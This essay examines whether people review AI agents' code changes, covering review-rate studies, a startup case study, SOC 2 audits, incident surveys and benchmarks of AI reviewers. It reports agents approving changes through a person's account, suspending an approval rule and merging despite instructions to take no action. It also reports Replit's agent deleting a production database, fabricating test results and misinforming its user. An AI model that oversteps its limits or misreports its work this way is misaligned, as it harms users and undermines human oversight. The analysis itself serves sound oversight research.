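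Among repositories with agent-written changes, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, so the shift wasn't limited to a few big projects. The median wait before an agent-written change was merged also rose, from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, though human-written changes still took about eight hours.

This is good evidence that people stopped merging so much agent output with no visible check, but weaker evidence of independent review. A pull request counts as reviewed here even if its author is the only person who commented, and review by other people grew much more slowly. Some of the improvement may come from new projects. If careful teams began using agents later than careless ones, the average would improve even if no team changed its habits.

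Projects that merged some changes without review did so selectively. In these projects, 69% of agent-written test changes were merged unreviewed, as were 41% of restructurings and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates were between 8% and 14%. The researchers take this as a sign that projects judge which agent-written changes are risky. The figure for restructurings is surprising, though, because few reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey would accept an AI-authored restructuring without an explanation. Many of those reviewers may have been thinking of other people's submissions, while the unreviewed changes may often come from a project's own developers.

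### Did reviewers grow less careful?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this improvement. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people in the AIDev data who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths, comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews.

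The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues measured how many changes were reviewed, and Yu and colleagues looked at what happened in the reviews that took place. Suppose people at first reviewed 50 of a project's 100 agent-written changes and left one comment on each. If they later reviewed 88 of 100 and left an average of 0.8 comments on each, total comments would rise from 50 to about 70, even though each review had become lighter. The study periods also hardly overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, around when the improvement in the other study began.

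The records also don't establish that the reviewers became careless. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have learned from experience that the code was usually fine, become overloaded, or started approving out of habit. They favor habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to say and more reason to approve. The researchers had no measure of code quality over time, and they acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

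The method of calculating the approval rate adds to the doubt, because it divides approvals by reviews rather than by pull requests. A change approved after two rounds of comments has an approval rate of one in three, while one approved after a single round has a rate of one in two. The rate would therefore rise if agents needed fewer corrections, even if reviewers were as strict as before.

The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues infer that changes waited longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time on the code, but the data don't show how long anyone spent reading.

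To check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues examined 6,618 pull requests labelled as human-written from the same repositories. The approval rate for these fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agent-written changes rose. However, about one in six of the 6,618 probably came from automated accounts or agents. Duma and colleagues found 1,044 such pull requests among those labelled human in AIDev, and removing them left 5,574. The two numbers add up to 6,618, so Yu and colleagues probably used the uncleaned set.

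*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis of AIDev reviews, also finds that people approve more agent-written changes as they gain experience, but reports no clear trend for human-written ones. It also looks for signs of declining effort in the wording of comments, which is difficult because the comments are short. The median is 11 words, and about a quarter have five or fewer.

Other evidence suggests that at least some reviewers stay engaged. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code, according to a summary by Rahman and colleagues. The extra rounds may reflect closer scrutiny or more mistakes to correct.

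Farrag used data up to September 2026 to look for comments that mention existing code outside the change under review. In one example, an agent had edited documentation, and a reviewer suggested highlighting a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. Of 92,042 comments on agent-written changes, 6.5% mentioned such code, and the method misses many more that do. A reviewer who makes such a comment knows the project beyond the lines being changed. But the figure covers only people who commented, and nearly all the doubt about whether anyone reads the code concerns people who didn't.

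### What had changed by mid-2026

The newest public data that include human-written changes as a baseline come from Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose that auditors test whether AI developers understand their own code, so a decline in review would support their proposal. Their data cover 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. They count a merged change as reviewed if someone other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks after it was opened.

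The researchers separate out 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in any one quarter, more than three a day. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, merges about 250 a month and would easily qualify. The researchers call these 42 accounts "fleet operators" because the accounts appear to rely on automation, but selected them only by volume and didn't check how much of the work AI did. The last row below combines the three groups, using the study's monthly counts.

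| Merged changes | Reviewed, January–March 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI mark | About 77% | 78.8% |
| AI mark | None found | 71.2% |
| Very high-volume accounts | About 49% | 19.8% |
| All merged changes | About 76% | About 68% |

Almost all of the overall decline comes from the very high-volume accounts. They grew from about 5% of merged changes to 15%, and people reviewed far fewer of their changes. In June 2026, they accounted for about 39% of merges that no second person reviewed. For everyone else, with or without AI marks, the combined share reviewed was about 77% in both periods.

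A project that tracks only its average review rate could therefore miss its main problem. Ten developers who have 80% of their changes reviewed may be a smaller problem than one colleague who runs many agents and merges several unreviewed changes a day. The drop among the very high-volume accounts is also uneven. When the researchers give more weight to repositories with more regular contributors, the June rate for these accounts is 44% instead of 20%, so a few repositories with very many unreviewed merges must account for much of the drop.

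The same adjustment leaves AI-marked and other changes at 78.1% and 78.2%, so the gap in the table probably comes from a few projects that merge many AI-marked changes with little review. In the projects where most contributors work, AI-marked changes seem to get a second person's review about as often as other changes.

Those reviews now contain fewer comments per line of code, though, with or without an AI mark on the change. In early 2024, people left about four comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes without an AI mark and 1.4 on those with one. This is partly because the changes are bigger. The study's totals work out at about 370 lines per reviewed change in early 2024, compared with 600 without an AI mark and 770 with one in June 2026. Comments per reviewed change fell less, from about 1.4 to 1.1, and were the same with or without an AI mark. The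 line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would read closely.

The Amplifying samples are more recent but much smaller, and they include no human-written changes for comparison. They cover merged agent-written changes in repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars.

| Period in 2026 | Merged changes | Had a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May–5 June | 230 | 55.7% |
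| 16 July–14 August | 268 | 45.5% |
| 30 July–28 August | 268 | 44% |

Each percentage has a margin of about six points from sampling alone. The two summer samples overlap by two weeks, so they don't confirm each other independently. The drop from spring is probably too large to be chance, but it may come from a different mix of agents, since their rates range so widely. (A heading in the December edition of Amplifying's index still says that most merged agent work passes a human, directly above the 44%.)

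The spring average also seems to give the less common agents too much weight. Claude Code had the lowest review rate, and it accounts for nearly four fifths of agent-marked pull requests in Amplifying's October count. Weighting the spring rates by each agent's volume would lower the average from 55.7% to a little over a third. This estimate is rough because each agent's rate is based on a few dozen changes at most.

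The choice of repositories explains much of the remaining disagreement. For review of agent-written changes by someone other than the author or operator, Agarwal and colleagues report 25% for the average project in a broad sample, Amplifying reports 44% to 56% in its sample, and Bodkin and colleagues report 71% at prominent AI organisations. The last two figures are less clear-cut because they depend partly on whose account opened the pull request. A well-known organisation has more staff and stricter rules than a hobby project with ten stars, and it also reviews more of its human-written changes. Bodkin and colleagues put that figure at 79%, compared with 48% in Agarwal and colleagues' sample.

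### Records from private companies

The largest dataset on private companies' work comes from Jellyfish and covers more than 1,300 companies and 99 million pull requests. Jellyfish's August 2026 report measures "AI-only review", the share of merged pull requests on which AI tools left comments or reviews and no person did. The share was 0.7% at the median company and 3.5% or more at the companies that did this most.

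These numbers are much lower than the public ones, but they measure something different. They count only pull requests reviewed by AI alone, and leave out those with no review activity. A company could merge half its changes without any comment from a person or an AI and still have an AI-only share of zero. Jellyfish blurs this distinction when it describes the 3.5% as work that ships without human review. The share of merges without human review must be at least as high as these figures, and could be much higher.

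The measure also covers all pull requests, including those that people wrote. Agents now account for 48% of pull requests at the top adopters. In February, Jellyfish reported 14% for companies in the 90th percentile, though the two groups may not be comparable. Jellyfish's headline says agents "opened" nearly half, but its definition also includes any pull request with at least one commit by an agent. If AI-only review is still only a few percent at such companies, then most of their agent-written changes got either some kind of review from a person or no review at all. The published figures don't distinguish between the two.

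Some companies are far from the median by choice. Vercel's risk classifier, for example, lets 58% of the pull requests in its largest repository merge without human review. Merging without human review is how the process is meant to work there, but it would break the rules at a company that requires a person to check everything.

It would be more useful to know how many agent-written changes and how many human-written changes merged without review by anyone other than the author or the agent's operator. Jellyfish could publish both numbers from data it already has.

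## Whether a recorded approval means a person read the change

GitHub's record of an approval doesn't show how closely anyone read the code. It may not show who made the decision either, because an agent can approve a change through a person's account. At a London start-up, every change merged over two weeks in October 2026 had approval from a second account, but an agent had submitted the only valid approval for 27% of them.

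### What an approval records

GitHub records an approval the same way whether or not a person read the change. Suppose Maya has to approve a colleague's date filter for the sales page. She might read every line before approving it, or read only an AI reviewer's summary. She might also tell an agent to approve the change through her account if it finds nothing wrong. In each case, GitHub stores her account, the version, the verdict and the time.

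Whether this matters depends on what the approval is for. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) lists accountability, the record of who proposed and who approved a change, as a role of the pull request separate from review. If Maya read only the summary, the record still correctly names the person who accepted the change, but it may not if an agent acted for her. Companies also use approvals to show separation of duties, which means nobody can both make a change and approve it. The record is good evidence of that only if each account represents one person.

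### 71 approvals at Bashi AI

Bashi AI makes software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for investment funds. Its engineering team consists of a technical lead, Adam Manji, and two software engineers. For *Who Approved This?*, Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' work.

The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and Manji associates 657 of them (84%) with agents. An agent's mark appeared on 229 of the 657. The other 428 had no mark but came from Manji's own account, which agents used for nearly everything. Enough transcripts survived to check 342 pull requests, and they confirmed that an agent had opened 330 of them.

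Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. One kept track of the work and merged finished changes. Another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals through Manji's account. None of the agents had its own account.

From 3 October, a change could enter the main branch only with a passing required check and an approval from an account other than its author's. Manji went back through GitHub's records and confirmed that all 263 merges met the rule, leaving out routine updates by a bot. They break down as follows:

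| Whose account gave the valid approval | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | An agent, through Manji's account | 185 |
| An engineer's | An engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's, with an agent submitting the approval | An engineer's account, with an agent's mark | 57 |
| Manji's, with an agent submitting the approval | An engineer's account, unmarked | 14 |

The last two rows add up to 71 merges (27%) where the only approval was submitted by an agent. In 57 of them, an agent had also worked on the change. GitHub displayed these as one person approving another person's work.

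Manji cautions that it is unknown whether a person or an agent decided each of these 71 approvals. Sometimes Manji decided and an agent passed the decision on. At other times, Manji left the decision to an agent with instructions to look hard for faults. Nobody recorded which approvals were which, and Manji says it is now impossible to reconstruct. The share that no person judged could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to close to 27%, even assuming that a person decided every approval from the engineers' accounts. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, the version that customers use.

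Before 3 October, agents also sometimes suspended the approval rule.

The study covers one small team, and the strict rule had been in force for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. But a company trying to reassure clients about their confidential documents has little reason to exaggerate a problem like this. The study is also unusual in having transcripts, since outsiders who study public repositories see only the accounts.

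### What the two engineers read

Manji asked both engineers to rate, out of 5, the statement that they had read and understood every changed line of the agent-built pull requests they reviewed. One gave it a 3 and explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." The other gave it a 4.

The first engineer has review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and the exact text of the review and decides whether to post it, but may miss problems the agents missed. So even for the 192 merges with an engineer's approval, the approval doesn't mean a person read the whole change.

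A long written review doesn't prove that a person read the change either. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. Together they changed 1,325 lines in 56 files, which would take more than three hours to read at the 400 lines an hour assumed earlier. The engineer may have read the code beforehand and posted the reviews together, or may have checked reviews that agents drafted.

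Some approvals involve almost no reading because the reviewer already approved the same diff. Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the pull request had changed after someone approved it. In 29 of those cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main one. The first engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort". Anyone who measures a team's reviewing by counting approvals will include these repeat approvals.

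GitHub also has no way to record a conditional approval. On 16 October, the same engineer approved two pull requests on condition that the team fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through Manji's account without the fix. Manji now thinks a reviewer with a condition should request changes instead, which holds up the merge.

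Both engineers said that review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. One found that a test that had passed the automated checks failed in three of five runs on a local computer. For the date filter, a reviewer could compare the page's totals with the managers' own payment records, which would expose the wrong date even if the code looked fine. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from two engineers answering their manager. Still, asking whether a person read every line can miss the most valuable part of a review.

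### Who merged 29,585 agent pull requests

In public repositories, agents almost never appear to make the final decision. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) classified 29,585 finished pull requests from the AIDev dataset by who started them and who approved them. They counted the account behind the first commit as the starter and the account that merged the pull request as the approver. Automated accounts merged 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of those merged.

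A person had completed a review of 33 of the 54 changes before the automated account merged them. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may still have set up automatic merging for them, so Chung and Hassan treat 21 as the most that agents could have merged on their own authority.

That limit holds only if no agent used a person's account. The classification treats an account as human unless GitHub labels it a bot or its name contains a word such as "copilot" or "claude". That method would count all 71 of Bashi AI's merges as human-approved. Chung and Hassan acknowledge that the logs show who carried out a merge but not who decided on it. They apply this caveat only to the 54 merges by automated accounts, but it also applies to the thousands by people's accounts. This was probably a smaller problem in their data, mostly from April to September 2025, than it is now.

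The account an agent works through also affects their results on who starts the work. They found that agents started at least 96% of pull requests made with Copilot, Devin and Cursor, while people started more than 95% of those made with OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. They interpret this as a difference in who directs the work. But Farrag notes that Codex, like Claude Code, works through the developer's own account. If Codex writes the first commit under the developer's name, the method counts the developer as having started the work. Codex accounts for 70% of the sample, so much of the apparent difference may come from whose name is on the commit.

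Copilot's pull requests reached the review stage 90% of the time, compared with about half for Cursor and Devin. But a request for review is enough to count, and Copilot automatically tags the developer for review when it finishes, so the 90% figure doesn't show how often a person read the change.

### What SOC 2 auditors ask for

Bashi AI cared about its approvals because it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accountant examines how a company protects its systems and customer data. Business customers often want to see the report before they trust a supplier.

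The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, writes the criteria. Under CC8.1, the criterion for change management, a company should authorise, document, test and approve changes, among other steps. The criteria come with "points of focus", suggestions about what to consider. In the version that AICPA (2022) attached to a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the point on approval calls only for a process to approve changes before they take effect. It doesn't mention a second person or reading the code. According to the letter, the criteria don't require any specific set of controls.

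The institute revised the points of focus later that year. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), the criteria themselves stayed the same and companies still don't have to meet every point. In *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, Wolf & Company, which carries out such audits, interprets the revised guidance more strictly, as calling for separation of duties so that nobody can approve or test their own work. A company that doesn't use a second person should therefore expect its auditor to ask what it does instead.

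Two-person review is thus optional, but a company that chooses it has to show that it works. Under AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), a "type 2" report includes the auditor's opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and the tests with their results, both of which a "type 1" report omits.

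Bashi AI chose approval by a second account as its evidence for the auditor. Manji expects the auditor to pick changes that reached production and ask who approved each one, whether the tests passed first and whether anything bypassed the process. An auditor who relied on GitHub would mistake the 43 agent-submitted approvals in production for Manji's own. Manji plans to disclose them in the company's description of its system. No auditor has yet assessed the evidence, so nobody knows whether disclosure will be enough.

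A clean report also depends on how carefully the auditor looked. In May 2026, the institute told the people who inspect audit firms to watch for SOC 2 work with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The institute was concerned that some firms rely too heavily on automated compliance platforms. All 263 of Bashi AI's merges would have passed a standard test for "approved by another account".

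### How Mirage changed its policy with its auditors

Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* describes how the company stopped requiring a person to review low-risk changes before they merge, though a person still reviews every one afterwards. In May 2026, it appeared on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under the title "We don't require human review on most PRs anymore", which leaves out the later review.

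Mirage used to have an engineer sign off on every pull request. Then its output of code changes rose by 146% in a year, adjusted for headcount, and finished work sat waiting for approval. The company worked out a new policy with its auditors, Richey May:

1. A script checks which files a pull request touches. If any is on a list of sensitive files, the whole pull request is high-risk. The list includes login tokens, encryption, database changes, outside software packages and the risk rules themselves.
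2. A high-risk change needs approval from a person other than its author.
3. A low-risk change needs one approval, which can come from an AI reviewer running Claude. Anything short of a clear recommendation to approve counts as a request for changes.
4. Every week, a person reviews all the changes that merged on the AI's approval, not just a sample. The company uses any mistakes to improve the process.

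The weekly review is most useful as a regular audit of whether the AI's approvals deserve trust. It may not save any reading time. If people read each change as carefully on Friday as they would have before the merge, they spend just as long reading, but nobody has to wait for them. Skimming a week's worth of changes that already seem to work would save time but weaken the check.

Customers can also encounter a fault before anyone reads the code. The date filter would probably count as low-risk under these rules, so it could merge on Monday and show the wrong totals until Friday. More seriously, the script classifies a change by which files it touches, not by what it does, so a new page with no login check could also count as low-risk if adding it touched none of the listed files.

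Other audit firms may not accept what Mirage's auditor agreed to. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on a forum run by the compliance software company Vanta, the pseudonymous RK asked whether anyone had passed an audit with AI as the only approver for some changes, and what evidence the auditor wanted. RK also asked how to stop Vanta's own test for pull request approvals from flagging every automated merge as a failure, a problem that can remain even when the auditor is satisfied.

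### Separate accounts for agents

Manji's main remedy in *Who Approved This?* is to give agents their own accounts and reserve approval for people. Agents could still open pull requests, comment on them and merge them once a person had approved. Only people could change the approval rule.

Separate accounts aren't enough, because on GitHub any account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. The project would have to count only approvals from a list of named people and prevent agents from using those people's accounts. Written instructions are a poor substitute for these controls. In August, an agent that Manji had told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests anyway. Of 45 standing corrections that the team later wrote for its agents, 35 existed only as text, with nothing to enforce them.

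The extra work looks manageable for a team of this size. Agents submitted approvals through Manji's account on 86 pull requests in the last three weeks of the study, or about six per working day. Clicking a button six times a day takes almost no time, but reading six pull requests takes far longer, and separate accounts don't ensure that anyone reads them. Manji therefore suggests that teams also state what an approval means. At Bashi AI, according to the first engineer, it means that a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, without necessarily reading every line.

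Companies that let AI approve some changes can use separate accounts too. Mirage's AI reviewer approves changes through a bot account, and a label marks the ones it approved. Mirage requires less human review before merging than Bashi AI does, but its records are easier to interpret because an auditor can tell which changes merged on the AI's approval.

Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account. The company planned to give them their own before the auditor arrived.

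## Whether unread code fails more often, and what AI reviewers catch

No published study seems to have shown whether changes of similar risk fail more often when nobody reads them. Production incidents have risen as teams use more AI, but that could be because agents write worse code, people read less of it, or teams ship more code. In the largest recent test of AI reviewers, the best one found 72% of known bugs but missed a fifth of those that people had caught.

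### What a fair comparison needs

To learn whether it can stop reading changes like the date filter, a company would need to compare two groups of equally risky changes by the same kinds of author. People would read only one group, and the company would count failures in both over the same number of weeks.

Comparing the changes developers already read with those they don't isn't enough to show whether reading prevents failures, because teams choose what to read. A careful team reads the payment code and skips the documentation, so its unread changes look safe even if reading prevents many failures. If a team skips reviews near a deadline, skipping them can look more harmful than it is, because rushed changes probably fail more often anyway. Meta's low revert rate for AI-reviewed changes therefore proves little, and the Claude Code team's fall in reverts has no comparison group.

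*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which greater participation in code review went with fewer defects after release. That too is an association, and teams that review more may also test more.

### Incidents can double while changes get safer

Here is an invented company that starts using agents and stops reading its low-risk changes:

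| | Changes per month | Incidents | Incidents per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year, all read | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0 |
| This year, riskier changes, read | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0 |
| This year, low-risk changes, unread | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
| This year, total | 3,000 | 40 | 1.3 |

Although incidents have doubled and two thirds of changes now ship unread, the failure rate per change has fallen by a third. Unread changes fail a sixth as often as read ones, which seems to support shipping every change unread.

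Neither comparison isolates the effect of reading. To measure it, the company needs to know how many of the ten failures among unread changes a reader would have stopped. If a reader would have stopped six, then skipping the reading caused six of this year's 20 extra incidents, and the other 14 came from the larger amount of code and any difference in its quality. If a reader would have stopped none, reading 2,000 low-risk changes a month would have been a waste of time.

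### Leaders report more incidents, but not in which changes

The most quoted link between unread code and failures comes from New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026). Hanover Research surveyed 200 US technology leaders for the company, all managers or above with a say in buying software. Of them, 62% said their teams often or always trust AI-generated code enough to ship it without checking it line by line, and 78% said production incidents had increased over the past year. New Relic concludes that "blind trust" is driving a "production crisis".

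Since 62% and 78% add up to 140%, at least 40% of the leaders must have given both answers, even if the two are unrelated. A link would show up as incidents rising more often among the 62% than among the other 38%. New Relic had the answers it needed to check this but drew its conclusion without doing so. These companies are also shipping more code, so total incidents can rise even if incidents per change do not.

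New Relic's explanation also weakens its conclusion. It reports that 94% of the leaders rate AI-generated code above human-written code at review, and argues that the faults appear only under real traffic. If that's right, a careful reader would have missed many of them too. New Relic sells observability software, which monitors running systems, and describes the gap between review and production as "the strategic opening for the observability category in 2026."

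In Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox* (2026), 89% of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders reported at least one AI-related production incident. The most common kind was a security vulnerability (53%), followed by broken code and bugs (44% each). A quarter reported an outage. Censuswide ran the survey in March 2026 for Qodo, which sells AI code review.

Qodo gives no equivalent figure for human-written code. Almost every company that has existed for a few years has shipped a bug that a person wrote, so 89% may not be high. The word "incident" also covers problems of very different severity. Aikido, which sells security tools, separated serious incidents from minor ones in its *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026), a survey of 450 security leaders, developers and security engineers in Europe and the US. Vulnerabilities in AI-generated code had caused a serious incident for 20% and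 a minor issue for 49%.

Company size probably affects outage rates much more than automated gates, which block a merge that breaks company rules. Qodo tries to explain the outages by pointing out that companies with more than 10,000 employees had the highest outage rate (40%) and were less likely than most to have gates. But companies with 50 employees or fewer were the least likely to have gates (56% had them) and had the lowest outage rate (7%). If every team had a 5% chance of an outage, a company with ten independent teams would have a 40% chance of at least one. The number of teams may not be the whole explanation, because Qodo sometimes describes the outages as the organisation's and sometimes as the respondent's team's.

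The survey also asked about time spent on manual review, its closest measure of whether people read the code. At companies with 501 to 1,000 employees, respondents spent about half an hour a week more on manual review than before AI tools, and 24% reported an outage. At companies with 201 to 500 employees, they spent over an hour a week less, and 27% reported an outage. The outage rates are nearly the same, and Qodo itself warns that changes in review time don't indicate incident rates.

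### Where "1.7 times more critical runtime issues" comes from

New Relic's report also claims that AI-generated code introduces roughly 1.7 times more critical runtime issues than peer-reviewed human code. Help Net Security reported this as a finding of the New Relic study and rounded it to "close to twice as many", but it isn't a result of the survey. The only link on the page where New Relic makes the claim goes to CodeRabbit's *State of the AI vs. Human Code Generation Report*, and CodeRabbit didn't study running software.

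CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, looked for problems in 470 open-source pull requests. Its *Our new report* (2025) gives an average of 10.83 issues per pull request for the 320 that showed signs of an AI co-author and 6.45 for the 150 that didn't, or about 1.7 times as many. An issue is anything in the code that CodeRabbit classed as a problem, including formatting and naming. Critical and major issues were 1.4 to 1.7 times as common in the AI group, and logic and correctness problems were 75% more common. Some issues would have caused failures, others would have annoyed a reviewer, and developers may have fixed many before merging.

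So this is evidence about who wrote the code, and even on that question it has weaknesses. CodeRabbit acknowledges it couldn't confirm that people alone wrote the 150 unmarked pull requests, so its comparison probably understates the difference between AI and human code. Counting issues per pull request may overstate the difference, because longer changes have more room for problems. In Bodkin and colleagues' June 2026 data, reviewed changes with an AI mark were about 28% longer than the others. If CodeRabbit's sample differed by the same amount, its marked pull requests would have about 1.3 times as many issues per line as the unmarked ones.

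A higher fault rate would make reading the code more worthwhile, provided readers catch the faults. CodeRabbit doesn't report which changes people read or what happened after the changes were merged.

### Incidents per change in 4,000 teams

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and managing their use of AI, has the best data on actual failures. Its report *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers in about 4,000 teams, comparing each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In August, Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) gave newer figures, based on the latest 12 months.

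| Change as AI use rose | Spring figures | August figures |
|---|---|---|
| Merges with no review by a person or AI | +31.3% | +76.3% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |

The most quoted of these figures, 242.7%, is hard to reconcile with the others. If incidents per pull request more than tripled while monthly incidents rose by only 58%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros reports that developers merged 16.2% more pull requests. The measures must come from different sets of teams, or a few teams with extreme values must dominate some of the averages. Faros required data from a minimum of only six companies to report a measure.

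Faros also describes the 242.7% as a tripling of the probability that a merged change causes an incident. But the figure is only a ratio of two counts, and some incidents come from old code, a traffic spike or a supplier's outage rather than from a merged change.

The August figures are more consistent with each other. Monthly incidents rose to about 2.25 times their earlier level and incidents per pull request to about 1.15 times, which implies roughly twice as many pull requests. That extra volume alone would have raised monthly incidents by about 97%, so most of the increase seems to come from shipping more pull requests. Pull requests also got 72% larger, so incidents per changed line may have fallen by about a third. This arithmetic assumes that all the measures cover the same teams, which the spring figures give some reason to doubt.

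Faros's data are weak evidence on whether skipping review causes incidents. Unreviewed merges rose faster in the August figures than in the spring ones, while incidents per pull request rose far less. One would expect the opposite if skipped reviews were the main cause. But the two sets of figures cover different periods and possibly different teams. Faros also doesn't make clear whether the number of unreviewed merges rose or their share of all merges. If the number rose 76% while total merges doubled, the share fell.

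Faros can't separate unread changes from the rest of a team's work either, because it reports incidents for whole teams and doesn't say whether the unreviewed merges caused them. It blames how the code gets written and thinks adding reviewers would treat only the symptom. The spring data also cover little independent agent work, since agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests without a person starting the task. Most AI use was by developers working with tools such as Claude Code and Cursor.

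Google Cloud's DORA programme found a similar pattern in its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. "As you use more AI, you're more likely to roll back changes," Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, said in Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. Google sells AI coding tools, so the finding doesn't serve its interests. But this finding, too, is about how much AI people use, not how much of the code they read.

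### Replit and Amazon

A confirmed case would need evidence that an agent wrote a change, nobody read it, and it caused the failure. Public cases that meet all three conditions are hard to find, perhaps because companies seldom publish who read which changes. Qodo describes two well-known incidents, and neither clearly qualifies.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database despite instructions not to change anything. The agent also made up test results and told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Limiting the agent's access to the live database would have prevented the deletion, but reading a diff before a merge wouldn't have, because the agent deleted the data while it was working.

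The other case is a series of outages at Amazon in early 2026, which the company linked in part to AI-assisted changes. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, acknowledged in an internal meeting that best practices and safeguards for AI coding tools were "not yet fully established". Qodo's account doesn't cover whether anyone had read the changes, and an engineer may well have approved them.

### Why few wrong findings doesn't mean few misses

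Teams that stop reading code mostly rely on AI reviewers instead, but the figures vendors publish rarely measure how much those reviewers miss.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that substantive comments now appear on 54% of the company's pull requests, up from 16%, and that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the AI's findings as incorrect. The second figure doesn't measure how many faults the AI misses. If a set of pull requests contained 50 serious faults and an AI reviewer correctly flagged 20 of them, with no false findings, its error rate would be zero even though it had missed 30.

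The 54% figure doesn't help much, because it counts pull requests that received comments rather than faults. Anthropic's breakdown by size has the same limitation. The tool finds something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, but only 31% of those with fewer than 50. The other 69% of small pull requests may have had no faults, or the tool may have missed them. Engineers who disagree with a comment may also ignore it without marking it incorrect.

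In one example from Anthropic, a one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have broken the service's login system. The AI reviewer flagged it as critical. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem, so requiring a person to read every line might not have stopped the change.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI code review set-ups on 174 old pull requests from open-source Python projects, each with one defect that developers had later discovered and fixed. Even the best systems found only about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful.

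Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, lets AI reviewers approve or block code changes. Up to seven specialist agents check a change for security, performance, documentation and other issues. A coordinating agent then removes duplicates, judges how serious each problem is and posts a single comment. Cloudflare first tried several existing review tools, but they weren't flexible enough. It then tried giving a model the diff and asking for bugs, but the model reported syntax errors that didn't exist and suggested adding error handling that was already there. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) credits the new system with "impressive accuracy" over tens of thousands of changes, but that phrase doesn't show how many bugs the system approves.

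### What the best AI reviewers miss

To count misses, researchers need changes with faults they already know about. Three tests from 2026 used different kinds:

| Test | What the AI had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), March | Issues that human reviewers had raised | About 40% |
| Yang and colleagues, October | One verified bug in each of 1,000 pull requests | 71.9% for the best system |
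| Pereira and colleagues, November | One known defect in each of 174 pull requests | About 33% for the best systems |

The newest paper reports the lowest figure, but it didn't test the newest models. The strongest model Pereira and colleagues tested was GPT-5.2, and they mostly gave models a diff and asked for a review. Yang and colleagues let agents explore a copy of the whole project, and their best result came from the more recent Claude Opus 5. On their test, the top score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months as models improved. The March test, which included Claude Code and Codex, is probably out of date for the same reason. Its 40% is also harder to interpret, because human reviewers raise many issues that aren't bugs.

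Yang and colleagues' test is the most useful for deciding whether people still need to read the code. Human reviewers had pointed out half of its 1,000 bugs, and the rest were found only after the merge. The agent wasn't told that a change contained a bug, and it got credit only if the bug was among its five most serious findings.

| | Bugs | Found by the best AI reviewer | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
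| People had caught it in review | 500 | 398 (79.6%) | 102 |
| It had emerged after the merge | 500 | 321 (64.2%) | 179 |

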